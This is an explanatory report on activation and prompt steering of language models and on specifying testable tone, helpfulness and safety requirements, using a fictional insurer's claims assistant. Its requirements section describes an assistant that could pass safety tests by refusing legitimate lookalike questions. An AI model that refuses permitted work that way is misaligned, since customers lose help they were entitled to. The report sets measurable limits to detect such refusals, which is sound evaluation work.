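# Specifying and verifying behavioral requirements for steered language models in enterprise use

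## How a model is steered without retraining

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft letters and search records, and they usually care about more than whether an answer is correct. A bank may want its assistant to be helpful, to keep a plain and courteous tone, and to refuse requests that could hurt someone. Software engineers call these non-functional requirements, meaning requirements about how well or in what manner a system does its tasks, rather than which tasks it does. Verification means checking, with a test or other evidence, that the system meets a requirement as written.

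An organization can try to meet behavioral requirements by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further to change its weights, the billions of numbers set during the original training. It can also use inference-time steering, which changes the model's behavior while it runs and leaves the weights alone. Most people who have set up a chatbot have used one kind, prompt steering, which means writing instructions into the model's input, usually in a system prompt that the model receives before the user's message. A less familiar kind, activation steering, alters the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

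### Where a model can be changed

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. According to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them, and the model predicts the next token from the final list. The lists that pass from layer to layer are the model's activations.

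For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* reports that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and lists of 3,584 numbers, while Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and lists of 5,376. A question of a hundred tokens therefore produces about ten million numbers in the smaller model. These numbers carry rich information about what the model is computing, but they are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An engineer cannot look up the number for politeness and raise it, so the usual approach is to compare the activations of many examples.

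Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, a toolkit from IBM Research, group steering methods by whether they change the input, the weights or architecture, the internal state during a run, or the output. A method can change the output, for example, by altering how the system picks each next token from the model's predictions. Changes to the internal state last only as long as the run. Miehling and colleagues call all four kinds of change "steering", including fine-tuning, while Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, reserve the word for changes to activations, so two papers on "steering" may cover different methods.

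### Activation steering step by step

Turner and colleagues built their vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference back in while the model continued some unrelated text, which made the continuation more loving. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds, because averaging over many pairs removes much of the noise. This version, which has four steps, is still in use, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) calls a difference between two averages "the standard recipe".

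1. Collect answers that show the trait and answers that lack it, keeping the two sets as alike as possible in every other way.
2. Run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average them for each set.
3. Subtract the average for the answers that lack the trait from the average for the answers that show it. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. When the model is answering real users, add v, multiplied by a number α, to the activations at the chosen layer.

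The last step is the formula

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation the model computed, h' is the activation that goes on to the next layer, and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Variants of the method add the vector only when some condition is met.

The second half of step 1 matters more than it may seem to. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions whose paired prompts differed only in the answer letter at the end, and they recorded the activations at that letter. Whatever the two prompts had in common then cancels in the subtraction. If the polite examples were also longer, v would push toward length as well as politeness. A small number of examples can be enough. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the sentiment, readability and topic of summaries with vectors each computed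 from 100 contrasting samples.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and a company wanted more formal answers. Two formal answers give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two informal ones give (0, 2) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so

v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1).

When a customer asks a question, the model computes h = (2, 2) at the chosen layer. With α = 1, the next layer receives (2, 2) + (3, −1) = (5, 1), and with α = 0.5 it receives (3.5, 1.5). With α = −1, it receives (−1, 3), which pushes the model toward informality. With α = 4, it receives (14, −2), which is far from anything the model computed for the four examples, and the later layers must still process it.

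Large values of α degrade the output of real models. Braun and colleagues found that beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, models began to invent facts that suited the requested trait, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range of strengths for the same reason. They also had to test every layer to find the best one to steer, and got the largest effects at layer 13 in the smaller of their two models and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger.

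The method assumes that models represent traits, at least approximately, as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues think this approximation holds often enough for practical use, and they cite successful steering across many concepts and models. However, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. It also describes a pair of vectors that each worked for its own task but, when summed, steered toward an unrelated third. Hewitt trained these vectors to demonstrate the problem, and a vector made by averaging polite answers may never behave this way. Still, the results show that a vector's name doesn't guarantee its effect, and that a test at α = 1 doesn't establish what the vector does at other strengths.

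Ramp Labs, the experimental arm of a company that sells expense-management software, ran into a milder version of the problem. Its engineers tuned three steering strengths on one concept and reused them for others. They found that a strength that was gentle for "expense management" could make the model incoherent on "17th-century Dutch painting". The settings did not carry over between models either. In the final presets, an α of 0.55 is the low setting for Gemma and the strong setting for Qwen. The choice of layers mattered as much. In their tests, steering five spaced-out layers of Gemma at 0.75 produced no unusable answers, while steering a block of twelve late layers at 0.55 made 83 percent of answers unusable.

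For this reason, an organization should test and approve an operating point, which is the complete, fixed combination of model version, prompt, vector, layer, strength and decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token) that it will deploy. Changing any of these creates a new operating point, and the old test results may no longer hold for it.

### Prompt steering, activation steering and fine-tuning compared

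| | Prompt steering | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's input, which a vendor's interface provides | The activations during a run, which in practice usually means open weights | The weights, or a vendor that trains on the customer's behalf |
| Cost to set up | Writing and testing text | Minutes of computing for the vector, then a search for layer and strength | Training data and computing for training |
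| Cost in use | A longer input on every request | Some loss of speed | None in itself |
| How to undo it | Delete the instructions | Set α to 0 | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights |
| Who can apply it | Anyone who can edit the system prompt | Engineers who run the model's server | Engineers with a training setup |

For many companies, the choice of steering method depends on their access to the model. The law and much of the literature distinguish the provider, which develops or supplies a model, from the deployer, which uses it in its own business. A deployer that rents a closed model through a vendor's interface can write a system prompt but cannot access the activations unless the vendor exposes them. So activation steering is mostly an option for organizations that run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on servers they control.

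The difference in access also means that results from prompting tests may not apply to steering, or the reverse. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that activation steering puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce, and supports this with attempts to reproduce steered behavior by prompting three open-weight models. It concludes that a weakness exposed by steering may not be exploitable by an ordinary user. A deployer can also infer that a model that passed its safety tests under every prompt tried may still fail them when a steering vector is added.

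Activation steering is cheaper than fine-tuning in the published figures, though these are old. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for Llama 2 7B in less than five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs. Either cost is trivial for a company. Finding a setting that works probably costs more. Ramp Labs generated 1,280 answers to compare eight choices of layers at five strengths, using only four concepts and eight prompts, and had another language model score every answer. A company with a dozen traits and real customer traffic to cover would need many more answers, and people to check the scores.

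Ostermann and colleagues rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse and both kinds of steering as easy. This is right about the model itself, since further training cannot simply be subtracted out, but it overstates the practical difficulty for an organization that can return to its old weight files. Fine-tuning does lack the adjustability of a steering vector, which the organization can also apply at half strength or turn off for one group of users. Add-on modules that leave the original weights frozen, such as the widely used LoRA, fall in between because they require training but an engineer can detach them.

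The same comparison rates the reliability of prompting as mixed, because small changes in wording can change the result, and that of difference-of-averages steering as good. Braun and colleagues assess steering less favorably, citing studies in which a vector's effect varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

Steering can't replace fine-tuning in every case. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), the startup Goodfire advises customers to fine-tune when they want to give a model new knowledge, because steering can only draw on what the model already contains. Goodfire was selling steering as a service at the time, so the advice ran against its commercial interest and deserves some weight.

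The boundary between weights and activations is also less firm than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues note that a steering vector acts like a "virtual bias term". A bias is a constant included in a model's weights, so an engineer could write a fixed αv into the weights and get the same answers. In a similar case in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights directly. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to activation steering with a strength that depended on the current activations. A company whose approval rules cover only new weight files, or only vectors, would treat the same change in two different ways.

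### Software for serving steered models

Researchers mostly steer models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which lets them attach code to any layer but is slow when many users send requests at once. Companies that host their own models tend to use an inference engine, a program built to serve many requests quickly. The best-known open one is vLLM, which gains part of its speed by restricting access to the model's internals. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the standard version does not let users read or modify activations. Until someone extended vLLM, organizations had trouble combining activation steering with efficient serving.

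EasySteer, which Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) developed at Zhejiang University, is one such extension. It wraps each layer of the model as vLLM loads it and applies h' = h + αv to the layer's output activations before passing them on. Its developers report that it produced about 7,074 tokens per second, 10.8 times as many as pyreft (653) and 22.3 times as many as repeng (317), two earlier frameworks. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU, with long answers processed in batches and all 28 layers steered.

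Much of that gap must be due to vLLM, since the older frameworks run on the Transformers library. For a company that already uses vLLM, the comparison with unsteered vLLM is more useful. In that comparison, EasySteer lost 6.5 percent of throughput on long answers and 12.3 percent on short ones. When the server handled one request at a time, the loss was between 16 and 21 percent. The developers used vectors made of zeros to keep the answers the same length, so these results measure only speed.

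IBM's vLLM Hook is a plug-in that does a similar job. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, report that a steered run takes about 2.7 seconds with the plug-in, practically the same as vLLM without steering, and about 25 seconds with the Hugging Face library. Version 1, from November 2026, reads a configuration file that specifies the steering method, the coefficient (α), the layers and the location of the vector. This makes verification easier, because an organization can store, compare and sign off one file that contains much of the operating point. However, individual requests can override those settings, so a deployer that tests one configuration but lets application developers override it has not fixed its operating point.

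### Evidence of commercial use

Few companies have documented any use of activation steering in production. Ramp Labs runs a public site where visitors can steer Gemma 3 27B toward a concept they choose, and calls it "an experimental project, not a revenue-generating product". Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* presents an 8-billion-parameter model that the company designed for steering, which is evidence that a supplier exists but not that it has customers.

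Goodfire came closest, offering steering of Llama models through an interface called Ember. It named the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the AI safety firms Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the users, but using Ember did not necessarily mean steering a live service. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two of Goodfire's staff, describes the production use at Rakuten as a system that detects personal data by reading activations without changing them. It describes the steering of a trillion-parameter model as a demonstration. Goodfire deprecated its public interface in February 2026.

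There is no detailed public account of a named company relying on activation steering in a service its customers depend on. Companies may steer activations without publishing anything about it, and a vendor could do so without its customers noticing. A company that wants to try activation steering has to base its expectations on laboratory experiments, many of them on small open models, and take its testing methods from ordinary software practice.

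## Writing helpfulness, tone and safety as testable requirements

An organization that has chosen an operating point needs requirements to test it against. Two people could disagree about whether a conversation meets the requirement "the assistant shall be friendly and safe", because it doesn't specify what counts as friendly, which customers matter or how many failures are acceptable. Depending on how strictly they read it, one curt reply in a million could fail the assistant, or almost any assistant could pass.

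Software architects have the same trouble with ordinary programs. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), give the example "The system shall be secure" in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*. This is too vague to build from, so they replace it with a requirement that the system, under normal operation, grant access only to registered users. A developer can tell from this that the system needs a login and a list of users, and a tester can try to get in with and without an account. "Friendly" needs the same treatment, but it takes more work because friendliness, unlike registration, is partly a matter of opinion.

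### From a scenario to a test

The architects' method is to write a quality attribute scenario, which states a requirement in six parts:

- **Stimulus:** what arrives at the system, such as a question, an attack or a request for a change.
- **Source:** the person or system that the stimulus comes from.
- **Environment:** the circumstances, such as normal operation, startup or overload.
- **Artifact:** the part of the system that the stimulus reaches.
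- **Response:** what should happen as a result.
- **Response measure:** the measurement that decides whether the response was good enough.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues then convert the scenario into a test case for a machine-learning model. Their example is an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One of its requirements is fairness across locations, meaning that wherever in the garden a visitor takes a picture, the model should identify the flower correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

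| Part of the scenario | Part of the test case | Garden example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus and source | Test data and where it comes from | Pictures from every section of the garden, grouped by section, in numbers that reflect what grows there |
| Response and response measure | A measurement and a condition for passing | Accuracy of at least 0.9 for each section |
| Environment | Context that the test must reproduce | Normal operation |

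The requirement has to specify the grouping by section as well as the accuracy threshold, because a high overall score can hide poor results in one section. Suppose the test set has 800 pictures of roses and 200 of succulents, and the model correctly identifies 95 percent of the roses but only 70 percent of the succulents. It gets 760 + 140 = 900 of the 1,000 pictures right, which is 90 percent overall, but it still serves visitors to the succulent garden poorly.

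Another of the garden examples shows how a precise-looking condition can go wrong. The model should identify blurry pictures at the same rate as sharp ones, and the test case checks this with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard test for a difference between two groups, at a significance level of 0.05. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference. This will often happen when the test set is small, so a team could make the requirement easier to pass by using fewer pictures. A company that wants a steered model to be "as accurate as before" would face the same problem. It would do better to state the largest loss it will accept, such as two percentage points, and require evidence that the loss is smaller.

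The mapping has no row for the artifact because the artifact in these test cases is always the model under test. For a steered model, the test record should include the full operating point as the artifact.

The SEI researchers built the method into MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), an open-source tool and process. Several modeling teams in one organization adopted it after many of their models had failed during integration, testing or operation. According to Brower-Sinning and colleagues, users found that it identified more of the relevant requirements and caught failures before production. The tool's developers gathered this feedback themselves and report no failure rates or comparison group. The teams also mostly built computer vision and prediction models, so the case for using scenarios to specify a chatbot's conversational behavior is mainly theoretical.

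### Four scenarios for a claims assistant

The example here is a fictional insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer policyholders' questions by web chat. A system prompt describes the assistant's job, and a steering vector makes its replies more courteous. The insurer prohibits the assistant from giving medical advice about an injury and from helping anyone exaggerate a loss. The insurer's numbers are illustrative, and a real company would set its own according to what each kind of failure costs.

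| | Tone | Helpfulness | Safety | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stimulus** | A complaint about a claim | A claims question that the policy and claim record can answer | A request for prohibited advice, open or disguised | A legitimate request that resembles a prohibited one |
| **Source** | An upset policyholder | Any policyholder | A policyholder, or someone posing as one | A policyholder with an honest purpose |
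| **Environment** | Normal operation, at any point in a conversation | Normal operation, with the claims database online | Normal operation, including repeated attempts after a refusal | Normal operation |
| **Artifact** | The operating point under test | The operating point and its connection to the claims database | The operating point under test | The operating point under test |
| **Response** | The assistant replies courteously and in plain words | The assistant resolves the question correctly | The assistant declines and suggests where to get proper help | The assistant answers |
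| **Response measure** | Raters judge at least 90% of replies both courteous and plain | The assistant resolves at least 85% of questions correctly | The assistant declines at least 98% of requests | The assistant declines at most 5% of requests |

Small changes to the wording in this table change what the test measures. In the tone scenario, "both" means that each reply must be courteous and plain. If 95 percent of replies are courteous and 94 percent are plain, the share that are both could be anywhere from 89 to 94 percent, depending on how many replies fail both criteria. An insurer that measured the two separately could report passing each comfortably while failing its own requirement.

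Because the scenario's source is upset policyholders, the test data must contain messages from upset people. The insurer could take these from past complaints, with personal details removed, and add messages written by its staff. Polite questions would be easier to collect and would probably give a higher score, but they wouldn't test the requirement. To match the scenario's environment, some test conversations must already have run for several turns, since an assistant may be courteous in its first reply and terse by its sixth. As in the garden example, the insurer could also require 90 percent for each type of policy, so that good replies about cars don't hide bad ones about travel.

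The limit on wrongful refusals is needed because an assistant can pass the safety test by declining everything. Such an assistant would fail the helpfulness requirement, but one that declined only questions touching on a prohibited subject might pass. Suppose that 5 percent of claims questions are honest ones of this kind, such as "Do I need a doctor's letter to claim for my injury?" An assistant that declined all of them could still resolve up to 95 percent of claims questions, well above the required 85 percent, so only a test made up of such questions would show the problem.

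The two limits also have to make sense together. If the assistant receives 100 prohibited requests and 1,000 legitimate lookalikes in a month, and fails at exactly the permitted rates, it gives prohibited advice twice and refuses 50 legitimate requests. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the advice. The insurer might decide that medical advice could injure someone, while an exaggerated claim would cost it a few hundred dollars. It might then set a separate threshold for each, since under a single threshold all the permitted failures could be medical.

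These scenarios cover how the assistant behaves while it runs. The architecture-documentation project arc42 calls them "usage scenarios". *Quality Requirements*, arc42's guide to one part of its documentation template, also recommends "change scenarios", which set a measure for the effort or time that a modification takes. A steering vector tuned for one model can't be assumed to work on the next, so the insurer might require that, when it moves to a new model version, its engineers can rebuild the vector and rerun all four tests within three working days. arc42 also describes a short form with only a context, a stimulus and an acceptance criterion, which may be enough for less important requirements.

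### Why the system prompt is a poor place to keep the requirement

The insurer's system prompt might already contain the line "Be courteous and use plain words", which some researchers would call a requirement. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) reviews work on "prompt programming", which treats a prompt as a program written in ordinary language. In this literature, a requirement is an instruction that conveys "an essential condition or constraint" on the model's output, and requirements engineering means revising the instructions until the output improves.

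An instruction to be courteous is a means of getting courteous replies, while the scenario is a standard for judging them. Many people write prompts as if one text could do both jobs. But the instruction includes no way to measure courtesy, and the model may not follow it. If the insurer keeps its requirement only in the prompt, an engineer who rewrites the prompt to fix another fault also rewrites the requirement, perhaps without noticing. The problem is more obvious with activation steering, because nobody can tell what the company wanted by reading a vector's list of numbers. If the insurer keeps the scenario in a separate document, it can use the same test to compare a prompt, a vector and a fine-tuned model.

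Putting unnecessary requirements in the prompt may also make the model perform worse. Breaux and Singhal cite research in which coding agents, AI systems that write software with some independence, were less successful when their files of standing instructions contained unnecessary requirements. A customer-service model may respond differently, but the insurer can test for far more requirements than it includes in the prompt.

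### What the ISO quality models offer

A team that writes its own scenarios can overlook a whole kind of quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish lists that help prevent this. The general list, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, divides software product quality into nine characteristics, including reliability, security, safety and "interaction capability", and each of these into narrower ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16443 : 2024* (2024) reproduces its text as an Indian standard.

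ISO/IEC 25059 adapts this list to AI. CEN's draft European standard of the second edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, was open for voting until March 2026. It adds qualities such as robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene in time to prevent harm to the general list. It also includes a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", which supports writing requirements as rates. No model could meet a requirement that the claims assistant always answer correctly, so that requirement couldn't help the insurer choose between models.

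The standards supply vocabulary and a checklist, but not the insurer's thresholds. The draft proposes comparing an organization's stated requirements with the checklist to see what is missing. ISO has a working draft of more specific guidance on assessing the quality, including the safety, of generative systems that take a text prompt and return text.

### What a model test can show and what needs the whole system

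Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, criticize ISO/IEC 25059 for mixing qualities that a developer can test on the model with qualities that appear only in the complete system. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment with other products without harming them. Someone who has only the model cannot test this, but the system's designers can derive requirements from it that the model's developer can test, such as a memory limit. The distinction matters most when one team or company builds the model and another builds the system around it, as when a deployer uses someone else's model.

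The SEI team, which includes the researchers behind the garden example, built an alternative list by card sorting. They copied 163 quality attributes onto cards from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, one from the travel company Booking.com, and merged duplicates to get 80 groups. Two software engineers and two data scientists then marked each group as testable on the component, as a system property that places requirements on the component, or as testable only on the system. They marked 44 groups as testable on the component, and 40 of those also as system properties that place requirements on it. They marked just 10 groups as testable only on the system. Several rounds of definition and sorting reduced the 44 groups to 30 attributes in seven categories.

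The team removed "trustworthiness" because it was a composite of several other attributes. "Friendly" and "helpful" are composites too. Splitting them into parts, such as "courteous" and "plain", makes it easier for people who write behavioral requirements to see which part failed.

Lewis and colleagues use "component" to mean the trained model together with the data pipeline that prepares its inputs and any processing of its outputs. By that definition, the insurer's component would naturally include the system prompt and the steering vector, while the claims database and the chat window would be parts of the surrounding system. Some of the insurer's requirements fit the published lists better than others.

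| Requirement | Nearest entry in ISO/IEC 25010 | Nearest entry in the SEI list | What only the whole system can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | User engagement | None | Whether customers find the service courteous, including waits and transfers to staff |
| Helpfulness | Functional correctness | Functional correctness | Whether customers get their questions resolved |
| Safety | Safety, for some kinds of harm | Health and safety risk consideration, resistance, compliance | Whether prohibited advice gets past other safeguards and causes harm |

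The standards cover tone least well. ISO/IEC 25010 describes user engagement as presenting functions and information "in an inviting and motivating manner", and gives "friendly voice guidance" as an example. This is close to tone, but a claims assistant that tells someone their claim has failed should be courteous without trying to be inviting. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 mentions "communication style with users" as something a provider might adapt in an AI service. None of the 30 SEI attributes covers tone. Tone is still easy to test on the component, because a tester can send messages to the steered model and show raters the replies.

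Helpfulness depends on both the model and the system around it. Suppose that the insurer's software retrieves the right claim record 95 percent of the time, and that the assistant always answers wrongly without it. To resolve 85 percent of questions, the model must answer correctly in at least 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89.5 percent, of the cases where it has the right record. A team that tested the model with perfect records against a threshold of 85 percent could therefore approve a system that fails. ISO uses the term "quality in use" for the effect of using a system in its real setting, which includes whether customers achieve what they came for. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary of the standard on that subject, usability means that users reach their goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. A customer who cannot act on a correct answer has not reached their goal,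 even though the answer would pass the model test.

Safety is the hardest of the three to classify because the word has several meanings. ISO/IEC 25010 defines it as avoiding danger to life, health, property or the environment, and the prohibition on medical advice fits that definition. Helping a customer exaggerate a loss is better described as a financial risk, which the quality-in-use standard lists separately. Disguised requests belong under "resistance" in the SEI list, where the word means guarding against malicious purposes, but ISO/IEC 25010 uses the same word for continuing to operate while under attack. If a contract requires "resistance" without giving a scenario, the supplier could test for server outages when the insurer expects refusals.

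The insurer can test refusals on the model alone, but a refusal isn't always the safe response. ISO/IEC 25010 cautions that in complex systems it is often very difficult to determine which behavior is safer, and points to hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong. If a customer writes that they have hit their head and feel sick, an assistant that declines to give medical advice meets the requirement as written, but one that tells them to call an ambulance does better. The response in the safety scenario is therefore to decline and suggest where to get proper help, and raters should score both parts.

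### Whether these requirements are really non-functional

The usual split between functional and non-functional requirements is clear for a payroll program but less clear for a claims assistant. A payroll program has a functional requirement to calculate the right salary and a non-functional requirement to do it in under a second. A claims assistant produces almost nothing except replies, so it is harder to separate what it does from how it does it.

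The standards don't clearly separate functional requirements from quality requirements. ISO/IEC 25010 lists functional suitability as one of nine quality characteristics, alongside reliability and security, which makes correctness a quality like the others. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 describes trustworthiness partly as a set of non-functional requirements. Lewis and colleagues define a quality attribute as showing how well a component meets its requirements "beyond the basic function", yet their list of attributes includes functional correctness.

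Of the insurer's requirements, tone best fits the label "non-functional", since the assistant can give the same information politely or rudely. Helpfulness fits it worst, because the assistant's task is to resolve claims questions correctly, which most engineers would call functional. Safety falls between them, because declining a request is a specific action, while avoiding harm in general applies to everything the assistant does. "Behavioral requirement" is a more accurate name for all three, but "non-functional" is still useful for finding the relevant methods and standards, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the requirements are optional or that testing them can wait until the assistant works.

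### The objection that such qualities are subjective

Even if the scenarios are acceptable, a score of "90 percent courteous" may reflect the raters' taste more than the assistant's behavior, because readers differ on what counts as courteous. Two remedies can reduce this problem, but neither removes it completely.

One is a rubric, a written set of questions that replaces the rater's overall impression. For the insurer's tone requirement it might ask:

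- Does the reply acknowledge the customer's problem?
- Does it avoid blaming the customer?
- Does it explain any insurance term it uses?
- Does it make clear what will happen next?

*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), the original proposal for the MLTE tool, distinguishes an abstract property, which a team could assess in many ways, from a measurement of it and from a validator, which checks the measurement against an acceptable range. In the insurer's case, courtesy is the property, the rubric score is the measurement, and the validator checks that the score is at least 90 percent. People who disagree about courtesy in general may still agree to use this measurement for this assistant.

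With a rubric, the subjective judgment lies in choosing the questions. An assistant that begins every reply with the same apology satisfies the opening question but may infuriate the customer by the third message. The insurer can check for this by asking some real customers what they think of the replies and comparing their opinions with the rubric scores. If the two diverge, the rubric is measuring the wrong thing.

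The other remedy is to have several people rate the same replies independently and see how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most replies are good. Suppose two raters each judge 90 of 100 replies courteous, and they give the same verdict on 88. If each had assigned the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

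κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters agree much less than a reader would assume from "88 percent". The insurer should clarify the rubric before trusting any score.

Experts also disagree about such questions at first. When the SEI team marked which qualities were testable on a component, their initial agreement was 0.539 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, which they call moderate. They had expected this because they had different backgrounds, and they resolved the disagreements through discussion. The insurer can do the same with a sample of replies and write the decisions into the rubric. The raters need to score the replies independently before discussing them, because otherwise the kappa will mostly reflect the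 discussion.

Agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since they may share a bias. Breaux and Singhal cite studies in which people scoring text for factual accuracy gave higher ratings to fluent text regardless of its content. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a rater who judges helpfulness by reading the reply alone is likely to be too generous. The insurer should have claims staff write down the correct answer first and compare the reply with it. This works for questions about deadlines and documents. It is harder where several answers would be acceptable, and practitioners surveyed by Lewis and colleagues named establishing a correct answer as a common challenge with language models. Using a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, doesn't avoid the problem, because judge models also make errors.

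### Requirements that only appear in use

Skeptics also argue that nobody knows all the requirements in advance, and that a company discovers some of them only when its assistant does something unwanted, such as being rude to a customer. Breaux and Singhal trace this complaint to Winston Royce, who argued in 1970 that testing was the first time anyone experienced a system's requirements instead of analyzing them. They also report that after seeing unintended output, prompt writers often have to add tacit knowledge, things they knew but hadn't thought to state.

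Steering may make this worse by disturbing behavior that nobody thought to specify. Breaux and Singhal give "respond in the same language" as an example of a requirement that a prompt writer can leave unstated. A model may do this reliably until someone adds a steering vector built entirely from English examples. If the insurer has Spanish-speaking customers, it should test which language the model replies in, even though the prompt never mentions language.

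The remedy is to plan for revision. Maffey and colleagues include two negotiations in their process, one before the first round of testing and one after it, because performance goals often change during early exploration. In the current MLTE documentation, negotiation continues throughout development, and missing information, unrealistic expectations or disappointing test results can each reopen it. ISO/IEC 25010 likewise recommends repeating the cycle of evaluation and requirements definition when actual conditions of use differ from those in the original requirements. The insurer would turn a complaint about a reply that passed every test into a new scenario or rubric question, and add the complaint itself to the test data.

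If a team may change its requirements whenever results disappoint, it can pass any test by lowering the threshold. MLTE's process lets stakeholders who are unhappy with the results ask whether the requirements are realistic, and sometimes they won't be. The insurer can let its test team add a scenario or a harder example at any time, then rerun the tests on the current operating point. But lowering a threshold should require approval from someone who answers for the consequences, and the insurer should record the old figure, the new figure and the reason. If the assistant resolves 82 percent of claims questions and the insurer lowers its threshold from 85 to 80, it should also record that the assistant failed the original test and that a named manager chose to accept more wrong answers.

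## Weighing the requirements with architecture tradeoff analysis

The insurer's requirements can conflict. A steering vector that makes replies more courteous may also make them less accurate, or make the assistant less likely to refuse a prohibited request. The insurer then has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. Software architects face the same problem in large systems, and the SEI developed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) to address it.

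### Where the method comes from

In the 1990s, engineers usually analyzed a system's speed, reliability and security separately. Kazman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (ATAM), compare the architect to a sound engineer adjusting a 28-band equalizer whose controls affect one another, without a spectrum analyzer. The Software Engineering Institute already used the Software Architecture Analysis Method to judge how easily a system could be modified. ATAM extended the idea to several qualities at once.

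Their worked example is a system that reports the temperatures of 16 furnaces to operators' computers. For three designs, they calculated the average delay of a regular reading, and the yearly downtime if the server hardware failed 24 times a year and each repair took 12 hours.

| Design | Average delay | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 5.1 seconds | 279 hours |
| Two servers, each backing up the other | 2.55 seconds | 18 hours |
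| One server, with software that estimates missing readings for up to five minutes | 5.2 seconds | 277 hours |

None of the three designs met the requirement of at most 60 minutes of downtime a year. The two-server design came closest and halved the delay. The number of servers is a sensitivity point for speed, availability and security because each depends strongly on it. It is also a tradeoff point because adding servers improves speed and availability but could make a system less secure, since each server is another target for attack.

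*ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) presents a nine-step version that relies less on calculation. The evaluators question the architects to find the decisions that important qualities depend on, and leave detailed modeling for later. *A Case Study in Applying the ATAM* describes how evaluators used the method at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in the same year.

### The nine steps

An ATAM evaluation brings together an evaluation team, the system's architects, its project manager and its stakeholders, such as customers, users, testers and the people who will maintain it. For the claims assistant, the stakeholders might include a claims manager, a compliance lawyer, the engineers who run the model and the staff who take over when the assistant can't help. They would work through these steps:

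1. **Present the method.** The leader of the evaluation team explains the process.
2. **Present the business drivers.** The project manager explains what the business needs, for example fewer complaints about curt replies.
3. **Present the architecture.** The engineers show how the model, system prompt, steering vector and claims database fit together.
4. **Identify the approaches.** The architect names the main design choices, such as a vector for tone and a prompt for the prohibitions, and nobody analyzes them yet.
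5. **Build a utility tree.** A small group breaks "a good assistant" down into scenarios and ranks them.
6. **Analyze the approaches.** The evaluators ask how the design will satisfy the top-ranked scenarios, and record risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points.
7. **Brainstorm and vote.** The full group of stakeholders proposes more scenarios and votes on which matter most.
8. **Analyze again.** The evaluators repeat step 6 with the scenarios that won the vote.
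9. **Present the results.** The team reports its findings to everyone.

Steps 5 and 7 both produce scenarios, but from different people. Two evaluators and two or three project staff typically build the tree in step 5, while four or five evaluators and five to ten others brainstorm in step 7. If the larger group votes for something that isn't in the tree, the architects have probably overlooked it. At the insurer, staff who take transferred chats might point out that some customers read a very kind reply as a promise to pay. An engineer focused on courtesy scores could easily miss this.

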